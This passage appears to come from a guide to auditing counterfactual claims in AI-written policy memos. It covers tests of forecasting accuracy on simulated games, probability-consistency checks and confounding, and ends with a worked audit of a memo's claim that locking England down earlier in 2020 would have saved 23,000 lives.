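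Equal detail means that both scenarios have the same number of dated steps and are about the same length. The reviewer who argues that the prototype would have been late anyway should write that version, starting from ordinary causes such as budgets and staffing. But imagining a scenario in detail can make it seem more likely to its author, so a third person should read both and assign the final probabilities, which must add up to 100%.

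To test a disliked claim fairly, the reviewer can imagine that the memo had used the same evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. Likewise, a reviewer who accepts three letters from manufacturers as proof that the ban worked should ask whether three similar letters would have convinced them that it failed. If not, the letters shouldn't count for much in the audit.

Effron and colleagues suggest more broadly that institutions should have people imagine both better and worse alternatives and consider giving them more or less weight, but they report no test of this. A reviewer who tries it should still write down the total first, because each additional alternative can inflate the sum.

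## Testing the AI system where the right answer can be known

Researchers can test an AI system on hundreds of what-if questions whose answers they already know or will soon find out. Its accuracy on those questions is some evidence of how far to trust it on a claim nobody can score, such as that an export ban delayed a rival by two years.

### Worlds that researchers can rerun

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had this problem with human analysts. After an intelligence failure, a review might conclude that the analysts would have avoided it by double-checking their assumptions, and that lesson might become standard practice. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, IARPA's description of a programme to study this, acknowledges that there was little evidence that such lessons were usually the right ones.

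For FOCUS, IARPA needed worlds in which someone could rerun history, so it had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations. One was Civilization V, a computer game in which rival empires grow, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. Philip Tetlock, who worked with one of the competing teams, says in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that the game shares three features that make real history hard to understand: complexity, chance, and early events that limit what can happen later.

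Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. The computer played the game against itself, and the forecasters got a long report on one game up to turn 500, by which time the Inca were by far the strongest empire. The question was whether the Inca would still have been the strongest if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The organisers could rerun the game many times without the river and calculate how much difference the river made on average.

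| Team | Who took part | Accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | "Superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Raytheon BBN | Members of the public who did well enough on screening tests, using an eight-step procedure | 0.37 standard deviations better |
| Charles River Analytics | A team from a research firm | About the same |
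| Control group | Students of intelligence analysis with no extra training | – |

These scores don't show why the superforecasters won, because they differed from the students in ability and experience as well as method. One of them, Ezra Karger, first calculated how often each outcome occurred in 50 practice games with six players each, which gave him 300 cases to compare. Raytheon BBN's result is more encouraging for a ministry that wants a method it can teach, although the screening tests may explain part of that result.

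The hardest simulation was a pandemic on an imaginary island. Forecasters saw data from one county and had to predict what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early. Epidemiologists advised the superforecasters and then made their own predictions, which one of the researchers called "way off". Knowing a subject well was evidently not enough to answer what-if questions about it.

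*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a 2021 poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, compared ways of combining the judgements of three-person teams. Each member made a forecast alone, discussed it with the others and then revised it. Including each person's earlier forecast in the team's average lowered the error score by 0.0066, even though people should know more after the discussion. Giving more weight to the members who were most accurate about what had happened in the game raised the error by 0.0019. If that finding is right, a good record on facts is a poor guide to who will be good at counterfactuals. But both differences are tiny, and the poster gives no margin of error.

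*DARPA Ground Truth* describes a programme in which the US defence research agency used the same idea, testing social scientists' methods on simulations whose causes were known.

### Changing a saved game

Karger later helped build a similar test for AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and give the model a report on it. One sample report has about 300 lines of text and six maps. The model then forecasts events between turns 90 and 270, such as whether an empire will have more than 25 cities by turn 240.

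For a what-if question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy continue. They can then score a forecast of P(Y | do(X)), the probability of an outcome if someone makes the change, rather than P(Y | X), its probability in games where the change happened on its own.

In the game, an empire has to discover a particular technology before it can become a republic, so early republics tend to be ahead in science and might have grown quickly under any government. Comparing republics with other empires across many ordinary games would mistake the effect of that head start for an effect of the government. Switching the government in a saved game avoids this problem because the empire's science, cities and neighbours stay as they were.

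The researchers tried two changes, turning an empire into a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast without knowing about the change and another after being told, and the researchers compared both with what happened in the altered game. All nine models in the main comparison forecast more accurately when told. Their average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

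These gains show that the models usually adjusted in the right direction, but the changes were obvious. In the sample report, the three empires with any money had 261, 325 and 455 gold, so another 500 would more than double each treasury. A model could improve its forecast of an empire's wealth by adding the 500, without understanding what the empire might do with the money.

A model's forecasts can also improve when it is told about a change and still be poor. On ordinary questions without a change, the nine models' average Brier scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

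### An empty "if" and a real one

A model might change its forecast just because the question contains an "if". Lee and colleagues tested for this with a placebo, a condition that changed nothing in the game. They used Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models.

| Question put to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.169 |
| An "if" that changes nothing | 0.165 |
| "If" the empire becomes a republic | 0.360 |

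The empty condition made almost no difference, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the jump to 0.360. That jump is a large fall in accuracy, which left the model doing much worse with the real change than if it had answered 50% every time. The placebo test is therefore evidence that the content of the condition mattered, but not that the model understood its effects.

The model may have misjudged what a republic would do, or the altered games may have been harder to predict, in which case even a sensible adjustment could have scored badly. To find out, a tester should also score the forecast made without the condition against the altered games. If that forecast would have scored 0.40, for example, telling the model about the republic improved its score by 0.04, even though the final score was poor. If it would have scored 0.20, telling the model made its forecast worse.

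The test has other limits as a guide to policy advice. The computer-run empires follow fixed rules, whereas a real rival might see an export ban coming and build its own factory. Language models could make more flexible opponents. In Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, they chose the strategies in 307 games of Civilization V, but that benchmark measures how well they play and not whether they can predict the effect of a change. (In war games such as the one in Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, a language model can also decide the outcomes, so there is no independent right answer.)

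The researchers score each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so chance also distorts the scores. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecast of 70% will still look wrong three times in ten. They suggest continuing each game many times and comparing the forecast with how often the event occurs.

There is no useful human standard yet either. Ten people answered 24 questions by spreading probability over five ranges of values. Their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over all five.

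### Probabilities that have to fit together

A reviewer can run some tests without knowing any answers. Suppose a model says there is a 10% chance of war this year, a 2% chance if two countries sign a treaty and an 8% chance if they don't. These can't all be right, because the overall chance is an average of the other two:

P(war) = P(war | treaty) × P(treaty) + P(war | no treaty) × P(no treaty).

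If the chance of a treaty is 50%, the overall chance of war should be 5%. The chance of war must be between 2% and 8%, whatever the chance of a treaty.

A trader could make money from someone who bet at the model's odds. The trader would sell this bettor a $1 bet on war for 10 cents, then buy two $1 bets on war from the bettor. One would cost 2 cents, refunded if there is no treaty, and the other would cost 8 cents, refunded if there is one. If war breaks out, the trader wins $1 on the bet that wasn't refunded and uses it to pay the $1 owed on the bet sold. The trader's profit is 8 cents if the countries sign the treaty and 2 cents if they don't, whether or not there is a war.

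*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten such rules into automatic tests and measures inconsistency partly by the profit a bettor could guarantee. On this measure, a ten-point inconsistency counts for more near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for two opposite outcomes score about 0.01, whereas forecasts of 89% and 1% score about 0.06. This makes the measure useful for wars and other rare events, where a few percentage points can be most of the risk.

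Some rules predicted accuracy much better than others. The best predictor was the rule that the chance of a treaty, multiplied by the chance of war given a treaty, must equal the chance of both. Across the models tested, breaking this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule in the 10%, 2% and 8% example, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. A second measure of inconsistency gave 0.77 and 0.06.

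The correlation comes from a small number of models, all from 2024, and arises partly because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a model that answers 50% to everything passes several of the tests. Adjusting one model's answers to make them more consistent did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate.

### When the question is about an action

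The averaging rule is valid for ordinary conditional probabilities, but a correct set of answers about what an action would do can break it. The reason is confounding. Suppose half of all crises are hostile and half are mild, and governments mostly sign treaties in the mild ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Hostile crises | Mild crises |
|---|---|---|
| Share in which governments sign a treaty | 20% | 80% |
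| Chance of war with a treaty | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of war without a treaty | 14% | 2% |

If someone imposed a treaty in every crisis, 2% of crises would end in war (the average of 3% and 1%), compared with 8% if someone prevented every treaty. But when governments choose to sign a treaty, only 1.4% of crises end in war, because most of those crises were mild to begin with. When they don't sign one, 11.6% do. Overall, 6.5% of crises end in war.

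Governments sign in half of all crises, so the averaging rule gives the two cases equal weight. Applied to the ordinary conditional probabilities, 1.4% and 11.6%, it gives the correct overall figure of 6.5%. Applied to the probabilities with an imposed treaty (2%) and with no treaty allowed (8%), it gives only 5%. A model that correctly answered 6.5%, 2% and 8% would therefore fail the check.

Even estimates of a 10% chance of war overall, 2% with a treaty and 8% without one can all be correct if the last two are for imposing or preventing a treaty. Imagine 100 crises. In two of them, a treaty would provoke a war, perhaps by enraging the army. In eight others, only a treaty would prevent war. Imposing treaties in all 100 would lead to two wars, and preventing them in all 100 would lead to eight. But if governments sign in the two crises where a treaty would provoke war and refuse in the eight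 where it would prevent war, there will be ten wars.

That case is extreme and requires treaties to reduce the risk of war in some crises and raise it in others. If a treaty never makes war more likely, the overall chance of war must lie between the two figures, even with confounding. A reviewer who gets 10%, 2% and 8% should therefore ask whether the model's answers assume that some treaties provoke wars before calling those answers inconsistent.

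Other checks are still valid. The chances of war and of peace after an imposed treaty must add up to 100%. The chance that governments sign a treaty and then go to war also can't exceed the chance of war if someone imposed a treaty, because an imposed treaty would include the cases where they sign anyway. Lee and colleagues suggest adding consistency checks to their simulated games in future. Those checks would have to distinguish questions about treaties that governments choose to sign from questions about imposed treaties.

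Conditional prediction markets have the same weakness. In these markets, people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and get their money back if it doesn't. Supporters of "futarchy" want to use such markets to help choose policies. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, warns that conditional markets share the problems of observational studies unless their designers are careful. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which a society that relies on such markets makes the wrong decision.

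*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses vitamin D as an example. People with high vitamin D levels are less likely to die, but they also tend to be richer, thinner, and less likely to smoke. Even a trader who thinks vitamin D does nothing should therefore pay less for a bet that a person will die when the bet counts only if that person's level is high. The lower price would be a sensible forecast, but it wouldn't be a good reason to take vitamin D.

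The refunds also mean that nobody settles bets on the option the government rejects. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) makes the same distinction for forecasts in general, between conditions that can occur and counterfactual ones that nobody can observe.

One remedy is to let a lottery make the decision in a small share of cases and refund all bets in the rest. A lottery is unrelated to hostility or wealth, so the prices would then measure the effect of the decision. The reviewer can use the same idea to word a question for an AI system. "How likely is a prototype by 2023 if there is no ban?" could refer to either kind of probability. The reviewer can remove the ambiguity by asking, "Suppose a coin toss in March 2019 had decided against the ban. How likely was a prototype by the end of 2023?"

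### Results that nobody has published

Randomised trials measure the average effect of an action. But a model's training data may include the results of any published trial, a problem shared by benchmarks built on famous policy findings. Trials with unpublished results therefore make better tests. For instance, a ministry that funds trials of job training can ask the AI system to predict each effect before anyone outside the trial team sees the results.

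Even recent events can be too old for testing a model, because its training data may include the outcomes. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* uses questions suitable for models whose training data ended before October 2025. The researchers ruled out Claude Opus 4.7, whose data ran to January 2026, because it showed signs of knowing the answers. A ministry will need new trials each time it changes models.

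The ministry should choose the trials before seeing any predictions, and include some that found no effect. It should check that nobody has posted early results online, and store each prediction where neither the system nor its users can change it. The system should predict the direction and size of each effect, and give a range for the size.

A fair test compares the AI system's answers with a simple rule, such as always answering "raised", or with the average effect in earlier trials, because coin tossing is too easy to beat. With 20 trials, someone who guessed each direction by tossing a coin would have about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If 14 of the 20 programmes raised earnings, someone who always answered "raised" would get 14 right without knowing anything about them.

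Sealed archives can play a similar part for historical claims. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock (2025), urge historians to write down what they expect closed records to show, and how confident they are, before the records open. The UK's National Archives, for example, keeps many government files closed for 20 years. Tournament organisers could also collect newly released documents and ask historians who haven't seen them to predict what they contain.

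An AI system could enter the same tournament, as long as the documents were not in its training data. A ministry's own unpublished files would be ideal. The reviewer could give the system the papers from before an old decision and ask it to predict the foreign governments' reactions recorded in the later papers.

Gill and colleagues point out that this tests claims about the actual past, so it can't test a counterfactual directly. It can still test what a counterfactual implies about the actual past, as the historians' projectability test requires. If the export ban held up the prototype because one part was missing, the rival's records should show engineers waiting for that part. People who disagree about the ban can agree beforehand which findings would support each side. The main risk is that the evidence never appears because the records were destroyed or never kept.

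### Forecasts that the claim implies

The theory behind a counterfactual may also have implications for future events. According to the memo, the rival could not easily replace the imported parts. If so, the rival's production model should also run late while the ban lasts, and the ministry can check that in a year or two.

A correct forecast should count for less when the event was likely even if the theory is false. Suppose the reviewer gives the theory a 50% chance of being true. The production model has an 80% chance of being late if the theory is true and a 40% chance if it is false, since such projects are often late anyway. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80% to 40%, or 2. If the model is late, the odds on the theory go from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises its probability to about 67%. If the model is on time, the ratio is 20% to 60%, and the probability falls to 25%, a larger change than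 the successful forecast would produce.

Tetlock's team uses the same arithmetic to connect distant predictions with nearer ones. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he describes early signs that autonomous robots would be fighting wars by 2025. Experts gave a likelihood ratio of 2.5 for a robot completing an army navigation course by 2020, and 2.0 for an unmanned aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by the same year. Someone who gave the scenario a 10% chance and then saw both signs would multiply odds of 1:9 by 2.5 and by 2.0, which raises the probability to about 36%. Multiplying both ratios is valid only if the signs aren't linked for some separate reason, such as a general rise in robotics spending that makes both more likely.

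The ratios are opinions, and Tetlock doesn't claim his experts' figures are correct. For a policy memo, the reviewer should get the author and a critic to agree on the events and the ratios before any of the events can happen. Otherwise the author can explain away a failed forecast, perhaps by saying the rival found a new supplier.

### How far a good score carries over

Lee and colleagues ranked 30 models by their ordinary forecasts in the simulated games and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on real-world questions. The correlation was 0.43 overall, 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead and only 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead. Models that forecast well in the games therefore had some tendency to forecast well on real-world questions, but none of these forecasts involved an imagined change, so the results don't show that skill at counterfactuals carries over.

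FOCUS is more encouraging in one respect, because a team of people with good records of forecasting world politics also did well on what-if questions about simulated worlds, although some of them had never played Civilization. Policy advice needs skill to transfer in the opposite direction, from questions with known answers to questions about real history, where the answers are unknown. Don Moore, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Quartz that he doubts forecasting skills transfer so easily. His research suggests that people who overcome overconfidence in one field may remain overconfident in another. Tetlock himself calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who reason well about simulated worlds will reason better about the actual one.

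The leap is shorter when the test resembles the claim in the memo.

| Claim in the memo | Closest test | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A job subsidy raised employment on average | Unpublished trials of similar subsidies | The country may differ from the places in the trials |
| The rival would have reacted differently without a ban | Altered games with opponents that adapt | Real governments have politics and history that the game leaves out |
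| The cabinet would have chosen licensing if one minister had objected | Predictions about sealed cabinet papers | The papers show what ministers thought, not what they would have done |

The test also has to use the system that wrote the memo, with the same model version, search tools and style of prompt. A model that scores well on neutral questions may do much worse when an official asks it to explain why the ban worked.

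With enough test results, the reviewer can check how accurate the system's probabilities are. Tetlock found that when experts were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% to 70% of the time. Suppose that in 100 hidden tests, events that an AI system gave a 70% chance happened only 55% of the time. The reviewer should then treat a 70% in its memo as closer to 55%, at least for similar questions. For a unique event such as the ban, this correction is a guess.

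A bad score can justify a firmer conclusion than a good one. If a system has a full report on a game and still can't predict what a change of government does in it, there is little reason to trust its account of a real cabinet whose records are incomplete. Before drawing that conclusion, the reviewer should check that the system understood the rules. All nine models in the Freeciv test could read the report almost perfectly, so misreading alone doesn't explain their bad forecasts.

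## A complete audit of one policy memo

Here is a short memo from an AI system to a health ministry. The memo is invented, but the figure in it is real.

> In the next pandemic, restrictions should begin automatically as soon as the virus is spreading within the country. Locking down England a week earlier in March 2020 would have saved about 23,000 lives. An automatic rule would remove the delay that caused those deaths.

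The figure comes from the report on political decision-making that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published in November 2025. A fact-checking agent would find the number on an official website and approve the sentence.

### Tracing the figure

The report's Executive Summary gave the strongest version, saying "modelling has established" that a mandatory lockdown "on or immediately after 16 March 2020" would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. Ministers announced the lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* used "Modelling shows" instead. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* said the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths", without mentioning modelling in that sentence.

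The model came from Imperial College London. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that locking down a week earlier "could have" reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their 95% range for the lower figure runs from 15,900 to 38,400. If we hold the 48,600 fixed, the number of deaths avoided is 23,000, with a range from 10,200 to 32,700. (That is a 47% cut rather than 48%, a difference too small to matter.)

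Critics objected in February 2026. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. In a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation said that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty. It had also checked with Neil Ferguson, who gave the evidence to the Inquiry, and he confirmed that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

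In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and pointed out that the main report uses "estimated" and "could have". He added that the paper had not made the scenario clear, and that the overall finding rested on all the evidence and did not change. That may be a fair defence of the Inquiry, but it doesn't defend the memo, which cites only the number.

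The reviewer now takes the tests in order and writes a short entry for the audit after each, shown here as an indented line.

### What changes, and what the advice needs

Applying the nine questions from the section on finding and ranking claims reveals a mismatch between the memo's counterfactual and the model's. The memo's author imagines a lockdown on about 16 March, with everything before that date unchanged. In the model, the voluntary measures begin on about 9 March and the lockdown follows a week later.

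> **Restated claim:** If ministers had introduced the voluntary measures on about 9 March 2020 and the lockdown on about 16 March, about 23,000 fewer people in England would have died of Covid-19 by 1 July.

The next step is to check what depends on the claim. If the true figure were 10,000, a ministry would probably still want to act early, so the advice doesn't depend on the figure being 23,000. But it does depend on the benefits of early restrictions exceeding their costs, and the memo doesn't mention costs.

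Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, compare the UK's whole response with an epidemic under minimal restrictions. They take 3 million life-years as the most the response could have saved and £1 trillion as a conservative cost. That is about £333,000 per life-year, more than ten times the £30,000 that the health service usually accepts for a new drug. This figure doesn't fill the gap, because the memo's baseline is the same restrictions a week later. An earlier start might even have been cheaper. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that it would have brought daily cases down to their 1 June level after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69.

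To support its advice, the memo needs to show that following it would reduce total deaths in a future epidemic at an acceptable cost. The memo offers evidence only about deaths in one past epidemic.

The historians' tests are about whether ministers could have acted differently. A lockdown on 16 March is a small rewrite of history, because Italy had imposed one on 9 March, Ireland on 12 March and Spain on 14 March. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023), Steven Riley, an Imperial epidemiologist who sat on the government's modelling committee, said that officials should have actively considered a lockdown from 23 January, when Wuhan began its own. In February, he said, officials asked the committee about school closures and delaying the peak, but not whether restrictions could keep the virus contained. Voluntary measures on 9 March are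 a larger rewrite, because somebody would have had to ask that question some weeks earlier.

Riley also stressed that people change their behaviour without orders, and that transmission falls whatever their reason for doing so. Sweden is the usual example. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020), Simon Wood used death records to estimate when people who later died had caught the virus. In Sweden, those infections began to fall shortly after they did in the UK, under measures well short of a full lockdown. One country is a weak comparison, since Swedes may live and travel differently, but it is enough to show that infections can fall without a full lockdown.

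> **Rewrite:** Realistic for the lockdown, harder for the voluntary measures. Some of the fall in infections would have happened without orders.

### What the model assumes

R is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. Knock and colleagues concluded that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. Their model represents changes in transmission over time as a curve that can bend only at 12 chosen dates, when the government made an announcement or changed a policy. If people began to stay at home on some other date, the model will attribute the change to a nearby policy.

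Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns*, rebuilt an earlier version of the model and estimated from the data when the curve bends. That change alone lowered R on the eve of the lockdown from well above 1 to around 1. They also corrected two of the durations. One was the mean time from first symptoms to hospital, which the original set at four days, although four days was the median in its source and the mean was longer. With these changes, R probably fell below 1 some days before the lockdown. A large survey of when people with antibodies had fallen ill also puts the peak of infections before the lockdown.

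Wood and Wit conclude that there is "no sound basis" for using the model to say how many people would have died under a different timetable. Knock and colleagues fixed some of the problems in their final version, where London's R now fell below 1 before the lockdown, but they kept the 12 dates.

If infections were already falling, the lockdown can't have caused the turn, but it could still have made the fall steeper. Johnson (2025), in *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of `Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*, makes this point about the lockdown of early 2021, when deaths fell by 28% a week. At that rate, total deaths in the long run come to about 3.6 times those of the first week. At 10% a week, Johnson's illustration of the decline without a lockdown, they come to 10 times, even though R is below 1 in both cases.

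The criticism therefore weakens "the lockdown would have saved them" more than "acting earlier would have saved them". Mark Woolhouse of Edinburgh University, a witness at the Inquiry, seems to have held roughly that position. He called lockdown "disproportionate, unsustainable and not as effective as was being claimed", according to The Spectator Australia's *The Covid inquiry asked the wrong questions of Neil Ferguson* (2023), but he also described February 2020 as a "lost month".

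Both versions have a harder problem. The curve reflects everything that affected transmission in March, including the weather and public alarm at the rising number of deaths. Ministers could have ordered people to stay at home earlier, but spring weather would not have come sooner, and people would not have reacted to deaths that had not yet happened. This is confounding, described in the section on effects estimated from data. Five sets of measures began between 4 and 24 March, and Wood and Wit doubt that anyone can now separate their effects.

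> **Model:** The figure is based on the assumption that the measures caused the fall in transmission. Critics have given good reasons to doubt this, and the data from one epidemic aren't enough to settle the question.

### Deaths avoided and deaths postponed

Knock and colleagues stop counting on 1 July 2020. They warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless ministers had also moved the autumn restrictions forward.

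Their other results show why. They estimate that R was 0.88 during the second lockdown, in November, but would have been 1.05 without the immunity people had acquired in the first wave, so infections would have kept rising through the lockdown. If an earlier start in March had left the country with half as much immunity, R would have been about 0.97, and infections would hardly have fallen.

Postponing an infection still had some value, because treatment improved. The share of infected people who died fell from an estimated 1.00% at the start of the first wave to 0.79% at the end. Even if every infection avoided in the spring had instead happened to a similar person in the autumn, about 21% of the 23,000, or some 4,800 people, would still have survived. Anyone whose infection was delayed until a vaccine could protect them would have had an even better chance of surviving.

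> **Horizon:** The estimate covers deaths up to 1 July 2020. Nobody has shown that all 23,000 people would have survived the pandemic, so "saved" is too strong.

### What ministers could have known

The memo's second sentence is about how another choice would have turned out, so later evidence can be used to assess it (see the section on hindsight). The last sentence blames a delay, and a rule to prevent delay can use only the information available to officials at the time.

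According to the Inquiry, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought and that the existing approach could overwhelm hospitals. On that evidence, a lockdown on 16 March passes the hindsight test. The model's voluntary measures do not pass as easily, because they begin four days before 13 March. Riley, who wanted officials to consider a lockdown much sooner, acknowledged that nobody knew in January whether Wuhan's lockdown would work.

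The speed of the epidemic is also easier to see now. Arnold and colleagues estimated its growth from data downloaded in July 2020. In March there was no random testing of the population, so a rule that started "as soon as the virus is spreading" would have depended on a few confirmed cases.

Without hindsight, ministers had enough information for a lockdown on 16 March, but probably not for the full scenario in the model.

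### Other ways to run the numbers

Arnold and colleagues used a simpler method with no assumptions about R. They estimated how fast confirmed cases grew in three periods, then moved both turning points a week earlier. This gave about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. They also cite two earlier UK estimates of 28,000 and 30,000.

The figure of 23,000 is the lowest of the four, so the memo's author did not pick an unusually high one. A proper m-value, explained in the section on selected conclusions, would need many more analyses, including some with a flexible curve like Wood and Wit's. Four similar answers are also less reassuring if they share an assumption, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that they attribute the changes in growth to government policy.

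Their growth rates can show how much depends on what moves. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day once the voluntary measures took effect, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. Starting everything seven days earlier removes a week of the fastest growth. The epidemic is then smaller by a factor of

1.21⁷ ≈ 3.8,

which is a cut of 74%, the same as in their simulations. Now suppose that the voluntary measures stay where they were and only the lockdown's effect comes a week earlier. This removes a week of 6% growth instead, and a rough calculation gives a cut of about 40%, or 18,000 deaths instead of 34,000. Knock and colleagues did not publish a figure for the lockdown alone, but theirs would presumably shrink too.

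Published estimates range from 23,000 to 34,000 fewer deaths, and all of them attribute the fall in transmission to policy. Changing only the date of the lockdown gives a much smaller reduction.

### From one wave to a standing rule

The recommendation is a forward-looking analogy, so by the standard chosen earlier, the important conditions have to hold again. The most important is how quickly the disease is spreading, because the benefit depends on it if early measures simply remove a week of growth, as in the calculation above.

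| Cases double every | Reduction from starting a week earlier |
|---|---|
| 3.6 days (England, March 2020) | 74% |
| 7 days | 50% |
| 14 days | 29% |
| 28 days | 16% |

Evidence from later waves fits this pattern. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, simulated earlier starts for three lockdowns in each. In most cases, starting one or two weeks earlier substantially reduced hospital admissions over the next 50 days. But starting the second lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect in either place. People had been reducing their contacts before it began.

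The next disease may also spread differently. Riley told the Inquiry that the SARS virus of 2003 killed a high proportion of those it infected, but people rarely passed it on before they had symptoms, which made it possible to control. A rule triggered by a high death rate would have shut down a country for a disease that officials could contain by finding the patients. A milder virus that people pass on while they have no symptoms can kill more people in total, and it might not trigger the rule.

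The memo doesn't specify a threshold for imposing a restriction, what kind of restriction to impose, or when to end it. Without a threshold, nobody can count the rule's false alarms.

> **Standing rule:** One fast-growing wave supports acting quickly against another fast-growing wave. It does not support restrictions that start automatically in every pandemic.

### The finding

The reviewer needs a few fixed grades, so that "supported" in one audit means the same as in the next. Four are enough:

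- **Established within bounds.** The evidence supports the claim, within a stated range, under every serious assumption that critics have raised. A large, well-run randomised trial can earn this for an average effect.
- **Supported on stated assumptions.** The claim follows from good evidence if certain assumptions hold. They are credible, but informed people dispute them.
- **Plausible but untested.** The reasoning holds together, but nobody has checked it against evidence that could have counted against it.
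- **Unsupported.** The evidence concerns a different claim, or contradicts this one, or the claim is too vague to test.

The memo contains four claims that need separate grades.

| Claim | Grade | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting both sets of measures a week earlier would have cut deaths by 1 July 2020 by about 23,000 | Supported on stated assumptions | Evidence that separates the measures from the weather and people's own caution |
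| It would also have cut deaths over the whole pandemic | Plausible but untested | Simulations that continue through the later waves |
| Moving the lockdown alone would have saved 23,000 lives | Unsupported | A run of the model that moves only the lockdown |
| Automatic restrictions would save lives in the next pandemic | Unsupported | A named trigger, tested on past outbreaks that fizzled out as well as those that didn't |

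The first grade is a close call. A reviewer who found Wood and Wit fully convincing would accept the direction of the effect but consider the number untested. In that case, the audit should record both opinions.

The written finding can be short:

> The memo's figure is a model's estimate for a different scenario from the one the memo describes. Earlier action would probably have reduced deaths in England's first wave, but the size of the reduction is uncertain and the share due to lockdown is disputed. The memo gives no evidence that an automatic rule would work, so the ministry should not adopt one on this basis.

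The memo's sentence about 2020 then becomes:

> By one model's estimate, if England had introduced both its voluntary measures and its lockdown a week earlier in March 2020, about 23,000 fewer people would have died of Covid-19 by 1 July (range roughly 10,000 to 33,000). This assumes that the measures themselves caused the fall in infections, and some of the deaths might only have been postponed.

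The new version is about four times as long as the original. If the ministry has room for only one line, "Acting a week earlier would probably have reduced deaths in the first wave" is accurate. It supports the more modest recommendation that officials design triggers for early restrictions and test them on past outbreaks.

### What official standards ask

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and analysts express it in phrases with set ranges, such as "likely" for 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts must not put the two in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

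The four grades are closer to confidence than to likelihood, so an audit that gives only a grade omits the likelihood the directive also asks for. A reviewer following the directive might write: "It is very likely that an earlier start would have reduced deaths by 1 July 2020. Confidence in this judgement is moderate, because the published estimates share an assumption that critics dispute." The same reviewer might call a reduction of at least 10,000 deaths "likely". The model's 95% range can't replace these judgements, because it assumes the model's structure is correct.

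The UK's Aqua Book, the government's guide to producing sound analysis, distinguishes verification, which is checking that the analysts built the model correctly, from validation, which is checking that it is the right model for the purpose. Wood and Wit raised problems of both kinds: the median used as a mean is a verification problem, and the 12 fixed dates are a validation problem. The memo adds another validation failure by using a reconstruction of one epidemic to justify a rule for all epidemics. Under the guide, analysts should also tell decision-makers how uncertain the results are, and the Executive Summary fell short on this.

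England had no comparable region that locked down earlier, so the Magenta Book's warning about precise effect sizes without a control group applies here. The statement "Earlier action would probably have reduced deaths" fits that advice better than the figure of 23,000.

### An audit in one hour

Few memos will get days of attention. With an hour, the reviewer should keep the steps that are most likely to change the advice:

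1. Write down an estimate before studying the memo's argument, as the section on the reviewer's own errors recommends (5 minutes).
2. Restate the main claim with its antecedent, baseline and end date (10 minutes).
3. Ask what the recommendation needs from it (5 minutes).
4. Open the original source and find the range, the assumptions and what the analysts actually changed (20 minutes).
5. Search for published criticism and any reply (10 minutes).
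6. Choose a grade and rewrite the sentence (10 minutes).

The fourth step gets the most time because it is the most useful. Knock and colleagues give the estimate, its range, the words "could have" and the warning about a second wave within a few lines of one another, but the memo includes only the estimate.

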